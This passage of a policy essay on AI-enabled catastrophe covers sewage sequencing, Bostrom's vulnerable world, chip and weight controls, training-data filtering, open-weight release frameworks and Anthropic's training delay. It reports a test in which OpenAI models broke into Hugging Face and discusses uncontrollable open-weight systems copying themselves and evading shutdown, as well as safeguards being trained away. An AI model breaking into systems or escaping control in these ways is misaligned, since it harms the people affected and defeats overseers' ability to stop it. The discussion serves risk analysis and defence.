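Nobody has used these defences against a deliberate pandemic, and nobody can test them realistically. Esvelt's claim that sequencing can reliably detect every exponentially spreading threat is therefore too confident, especially since SecureBio cannot yet say how much measles it misses. There is some indirect evidence that SecureBio's software, which also looks for signs of genetic engineering, can detect engineered material in real sewage, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports 43 correct alerts for harmless sequences, mostly contamination from other work in a partner's laboratory.

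Health agencies could test their sewage monitoring by adding a harmless genetic marker without telling the analysts, then timing how long they take to report it. They could also rehearse delivering respirators to a city's power workers. A filter removes particles in the same way whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so physical defences depend less on guessing an attacker's plan. But a deliberate release would leave less time to respond, since many cities could have cases at once and compete for the same supplies.

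### If natural outbreaks deserve the money first

Many biologists used to say that nature is the greatest bioterrorist, meaning that people could not match its ability to produce new diseases. Sceptics can point to several outbreaks in 2026 that were not attacks. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) lists one of the largest Ebola outbreaks on record, a hantavirus cluster linked to a cruise ship, and one of the biggest foodborne outbreaks in American history. Esvelt replies that the saying may have been true a decade earlier, but that biotechnology has advanced since, and that natural viruses do not emerge in several airports at once.

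Governments can buy most of these defences without settling this argument, because sewage sequencing finds natural viruses every week and cleaner air protects people from ordinary flu. The sceptics' point matters more when the choice is between an airport laboratory in a rich country and a clinic near the Ebola outbreak. The clinic helps patients now, and doctors there may also be the first to notice a new disease, so a global detection budget should pay for the clinic as well as the laboratory.

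Everyday benefits can also protect funding, because an employer who sees fewer sick days has a reason to keep paying. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. But not every measure pays for itself. In 2022, far-UVC lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, their infections cost about $20,000 a year. A 12% reduction would save only $2,400, so the lamps would have to cost less than a quarter of the lowest 2022 price to break even. A crowded waiting room is a better place to start than an office, and cheaper ventilation may be a better purchase for both. Current estimates for far-UVC, including those in *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, rely on modelled infections, so the trials could change these conclusions.

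Respirator stockpiles are the least useful of these defences in ordinary times. Hospital staff and people with weak immune systems could use some of the equipment, but most of it would sit in warehouses until a disaster. No employer will buy respirators to reduce sick days, so a stockpile needs a long-term public contract that covers replacements as well as the first purchase.

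## What to do when defence cannot keep up

Societies usually adapt to a danger by learning from the losses it causes. Road deaths, for example, rose for decades before seat belts and speed limits helped bring them down. This method fails if the first successful attack kills a large part of the population, or if attackers get the capability before the defence is ready.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that such capabilities may be coming. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to release nuclear energy using only glass, metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. Anyone could then have built a weapon at home that could destroy a city, and governments could not have banned the materials because they are in everyday use. Nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would require materials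 that are hard to obtain.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He considers the current arrangements dangerous because states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can make all states cooperate, and among billions of people a few will want to cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

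A simple calculation shows why ordinary defence may not be enough. Suppose *n* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year:

*chance of at least one catastrophe in t years = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)*

If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the risk of at least one such attack over ten years is about 63%. Stopping four in five of these attacks would be a very good result against ordinary crime, but here it leaves a risk of 18%. To reduce the risk to 1%, defenders would have to stop 99 of every 100.

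Bostrom considers having governments restrict the technology, try to reduce the number of people who want to do harm, or build much stronger policing and global governance. His most disturbing illustration is a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers check what it finds. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of global output. He does not recommend building such a system now, and accepts that it could entrench a tyranny, which might itself be a catastrophe.

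The thought experiment shows that a society can be unlucky, but not that any particular capability is as bad as easy nukes. The surveillance also might not work. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,000 false alarms to investigate daily. Still, the fact that past societies adapted does not rule out a capability of this kind, because a society that failed completely would not be here to serve as a counterexample.

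### Denying access to terrorists

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose something less drastic in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their main example of a group with the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could have supplied the guidance it lacked on how to design a pathogen, obtain materials and spread the result.

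One proposed programme combines chip tracking, partly through features in the chips' firmware, with security for model weights and safeguards in the models developers offer to the public. If all three worked, a cult could not train a dangerous model, steal one or get help from a hosted one.

All of these measures come before an irreversible release. Once weights are public, guarding the original copy is useless and users can train the safeguards away, which leaves only control of the hardware. Toner's main objection is that hardware controls also weaken as a fixed capability gets cheaper to run. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want only a year or two of delay, better protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders. They are also often at least as worried about AI systems taking over as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists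 because that sounds more respectable.

If that is right, much of the argument is about how long denial can last. A chip-tracking system that keeps a capability from terrorists for two years would fail as permanent nonproliferation, but it would still be a success if engineers used those years to secure the power grid. Hendrycks and his co-authors want permanent denial, though, and for easy nukes they would have a point, since no amount of extra time would produce a defence.

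### Where Toner's argument stops

Toner acknowledges that her strategy would fail under some conditions. She says she wouldn't much like society's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval, a geopolitical crisis and AI systems that might escape control. Because these problems would compete for the same officials, engineers and money, a six-month buffer that may be enough for one of them could be far too short for all four.

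She also considers the hope that defenders can always use the newest closed model against attackers who have an older public one, and thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Software maintainers' experience in 2026 supports her caution, because Mythos Preview could find flaws much faster than people could repair them.

Her argument covers only fixed capabilities used by people. For the most advanced systems at any given time, she is more open to some of the controls that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. Chip export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement, but they can limit how many organisations build clusters with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Similarly, firmware features that would be a poor defence against terrorists might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

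### If the weights of an uncontrollable system were public

People have long dealt with criminals who have better tools, but they have almost no experience with machines that are more capable than humans and pursue aims their makers did not intend. The number of people willing to attack is a poor guide to the danger from such a system, because one careless user who gave it a goal, a bank account and an internet connection might be enough to create that danger. Prison would not deter the system, and it might copy itself.

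OpenAI was able to end the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face because the models ran on its own computers. Nobody could shut down every copy of an open model. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that the training Anthropic relies on to keep its models within limits offers little or no protection in open models. A developer could publish a corrected version, but the people most likely to cause an accident may be the least likely to install it.

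Tse and colleagues give a weak reason for leaving loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. But they argue for stricter limits on open-weight models because developers cannot watch how people use them, keep their safeguards in place or withdraw them. Those problems would matter at least as much if a model was hard to control.

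Some responses would remain, at least for a while:

- Companies that rent out large computers could refuse to run the system. A very large model has few places to run at first, though compression and cheaper hardware would increase the number.
- Banks, cloud companies and websites could close accounts that a running copy uses to get money, computing and stolen passwords.
- Governments could guard the large clusters needed to train a more capable successor. A copy of the weights does not improve on its own.
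- Researchers could study the public weights to learn how the system behaves and how to recognise it on a network.

These measures would be most useful in the first hours and days, before many people had a copy. They could contain a system that is troublesome but no better than its opponents at hacking and planning. There is no good reason to expect them to work against a system that is much better than its opponents, so protection from such systems has to come mostly from not publishing their weights.

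### Signs that a capability belongs in this class

Adaptation is probably not enough if one successful use of a capability could be catastrophic, the necessary defences take longer to build than the adaptation buffer lasts, and no bottleneck remains. If the capability instead causes thousands of small losses, there is time to learn from them. If defences are ready in time, they can prevent a disaster, and if a bottleneck remains, governments can intervene there.

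| Capability | Could one success be catastrophic? | Does defence take longer than the buffer? | Are the bottlenecks gone? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a web browser | Rarely | Yes, for people who update slowly | Mostly | Repair, and limit the damage |
| Making fake sexual images | No, though it can devastate the victim | Partly | No, because platforms can remove them | Removal and punishment |
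| Rebuilding a known dangerous virus | Yes | Yes | No, because it still takes DNA and laboratory skill | Guard the bottlenecks while building defences |
| The same, with unscreened DNA machines and expert AI advice | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Prevent this combination |
| An AI system that people cannot control and can run at home | Possibly | Nobody knows | Yes | Do not release the weights |

The table suggests planners should watch how capabilities combine. Rebuilding a virus becomes much harder to defend against when a benchtop DNA synthesiser and a good AI adviser are both easy to get, even if each seemed tolerable alone. Preserving one bottleneck, such as sequence checks built into the synthesiser, can therefore keep a capability out of the worst class.

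It is better still to stop before anyone develops the capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions scientists' warnings about "mirror bacteria". Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so the bacteria might escape immune defences. Nobody appears to have made one. Since there is no sample to steal or demonstration to copy, a decision not to fund the work can still prevent the danger, which no later recall could do.

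If a capability with all three signs has already spread, the remaining options have serious drawbacks. One is to remove the target, as the BBC and others did when they limited access to their websites during the PHP emergency. The operator of a dam could similarly return to manual controls until engineers had replaced its software. Another is to concentrate protection on what people need to survive, such as water, food and hospitals, and accept losses elsewhere. Police can also get warrants to watch the small number of people whose purchases or threats give specific grounds for suspicion, without watching everyone. Even restrictions that some attackers can evade are worth reconsidering, because delaying half of 1,000 potential attackers for a year would cut that year's risk in the earlier example from 9.5% to about 4.9%.

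### Checking the warnings against events

People who warn of catastrophe and people who dismiss the warnings can both be wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, tries to make the warnings testable with nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others also sketch two hypothetical attacks and examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack.

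Writing the predictions down now is valuable because people can easily claim after an attack that the cause was obvious. But predictions about how an attack will happen can be scored only if one happens, so without an attack they provide little evidence about whether the danger was real. If an attack does happen and several predictions turn out to be wrong, planners should question the theory behind them and redirect the defences that relied on it.

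A few years without a major attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose pessimists put the chance of a major attack at 20% a year and sceptics put it at 1%, and a planner thinks each view equally likely. The chance of two years without an attack is 64% if the pessimists are right and 98% if the sceptics are. After two such years, the planner should lower the probability of the pessimists' view from 50% to about 40%, which is too small a change to justify cancelling a programme.

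Looking for early signs would be more informative than waiting for a disaster. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in combat and in daily operations. This shows that a violent group can adopt the tools, but not that AI has enabled the group to cause mass casualties. Governments would learn more from failed plots, attempted purchases and the questions that arrested suspects had asked a model.

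### Learning from one release before the next

After an irreversible release, developers and governments should find out which of their assumptions failed. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta began taking applications for access, so a developer that plans to give many outsiders similar access should assume the weights may become public within days. If an independent laboratory catches up sooner than expected, the next estimate of the buffer should be shorter. If the weights stay secret but hospitals miss the deadline for repairs, the developer has to allow more time or help them directly.

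Delaying the release of the next dangerous capability can reduce harm even if the capability will eventually spread. Developers often treat that eventual spread as a reason to release it themselves. Suppose a rival would publish an equivalent model in nine months, and public access causes $40 million of harm a month. Publishing today would add $360 million of harm and give people nine fewer months to build defences that would reduce the harm after the rival's release. A developer would have to show that the benefits of nine months of earlier access were larger than both losses.

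The prediction can also be partly self-fulfilling, since each laboratory that acts on it gives the others another reason to publish. A harmful capability may also stay harmful for a very long time. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, observes that better safety methods in 2035 will not be added to copies of today's models, while some of what those models can do, particularly in biology, may be just as deadly then. This point does not depend on his forecasts about specific attacks, which are guesses.

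### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Nobody can maintain a safeguard on other people's copies of a model, so the most durable protection is to keep the model from ever acquiring the dangerous capability. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents related to biological threats out of a large collection of training text, using a search for suspicious terms followed by a classifier. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and compared those trained on the filtered text with those trained on all of it.

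The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well on everything else the researchers measured. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, as an attacker could do with public weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,500 books. By the researchers' measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards added after training.

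This is a much better result than developers get by trying to make a finished model forget. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke the best "unlearning" methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, because those methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. Many people now use AI models as agents that search the web and read files, so filtering must be combined with limits on easy access to dangerous material. The experiment also used small models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be able to work out more from the harmless science it has read. A state with its own experts and data could also train for longer than the researchers did.

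It is unclear how well filtering training data would work for hacking. A model has to understand software flaws to repair them, so removing every document about flaws would damage a useful skill. Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities. Filtering is therefore most promising for narrow knowledge that few honest users need. It has to happen before training begins, so it cannot be applied to a model that is already public.

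### Tying release to what society can withstand

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 gives developers a procedure for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Developers assess how dangerous the model is by considering the settings in which people will use it, who might misuse it, and what it could do if a skilled attacker retrained it. They then compare that danger with society's resilience. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable later, if by then every DNA supplier screened its orders.

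The result is one of three zones. Developers can publish models in the green zone in full. Models in the yellow zone get a restricted or gradual release. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 to approved researchers first, for two weeks. Developers suspend the release of models in the red zone. The limits are stricter than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because publication reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded teams, and one of those teams can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

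Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change a model's training, tools or form of release. This would catch some surprises, such as a model that becomes far more dangerous once it can use laboratory software, but not a technique that someone invents after the model is published. If a published model later moves into the red zone, the only responses left in the framework are those by other people, such as hosting sites and defenders.

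The framework's main weakness is that it gives no number at which danger exceeds resilience. It relies on an overall judgement, which may be made by the same developer that wants to publish. Özcan and colleagues, who also propose tiers of openness based on risk assessment, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models. An outside body could at least require a developer to name the defences it relies on and show that they work. It makes sense to start a capability with all three signs of the worst class in the red zone and require strong evidence to move it out.

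*Deep Ignorance*, the Belfer paper and the framework all conclude that protection has to come before release. The reasoning is sound, but these are not three independent findings, because Casper co-wrote the two papers and gave feedback on the framework.

### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), follows one from September in which he argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. Pretraining, the first stage of training, will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks that no incident prompted. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining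 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), are better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

Six weeks is a serious concession for Anthropic, whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away, but it does much less for the world. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, because other companies keep working in the meantime and Anthropic is continuing its own smaller-scale research.

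A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The waits add up over successive models, but each has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

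These figures measure different things, since superintelligence comes later than the first dangerous capabilities. They also come from the same forecasting model, which nobody can yet check against events. But Anthropic's delay alone would give a hospital time to replace its computers only if the figures were wrong by a large factor.

The delay may still be worthwhile because of what Anthropic does with it. Suppose the next model would give defenders a five-month buffer, but there is a 10% chance that a thief would immediately take the weights and publish them. The expected loss is about 15 days of buffer. If six weeks of security work halves the chance of theft, it saves more than seven days on average, about three times the two to three days that the postponement itself adds. The theft figures are invented, but they show how a short delay for a specific repair can help defenders more than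 the postponement alone would.

### One company's delay and everyone's

The effect of a delay also depends on which date it moves. Postponing a capability's first appearance without postponing its public release shortens the adaptation buffer between them. Suppose a leading company would develop a dangerous capability in month 12, a closed rival would follow in month 14, and an independent developer would publish an open-weight equivalent in month 18. If only the leading company delays, by two months or more, the buffer shrinks from six months to four.

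| Who delays by three months | First appearance | Public release | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Only the leading company | Month 14 | Month 18 | 4 months |
| Both closed companies | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| All three developers | Month 15 | Month 21 | 6 months |
| Only the open-weight developer | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |

For misuse, the best row is the last one. Defenders get the capability on time and attackers get it late, provided that the closed companies share access with the people who need it. When only the leading company waits, the public release comes no later, and defenders lose two months with a model that could have helped them. (In practice the open-weight developer may learn from the leader's products, in which case the leader's delay would slow it too.)

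The ranking changes if the main fear is losing control of the system. That danger can begin inside the company that first builds the system, so the date it is first built matters most. If only the leading company delays, it gains just two months, because its rival builds the system first. If both closed companies wait, they gain the full three months.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of the leading companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together, which it says do not yet exist. It does not call for a slowdown to begin immediately.

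Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much coordination is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refuses, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it safely can.

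The strategy depends heavily on how much more time safety research needs. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If one extra year would be enough, American companies acting together could get much of that time by giving up their lead. If the research needs five years, they would have to either fall behind or reach an agreement with China. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, but a five-year delay would be much harder to arrange at short notice, so governments have reason to develop ways to verify an agreement before they know whether they will need one.
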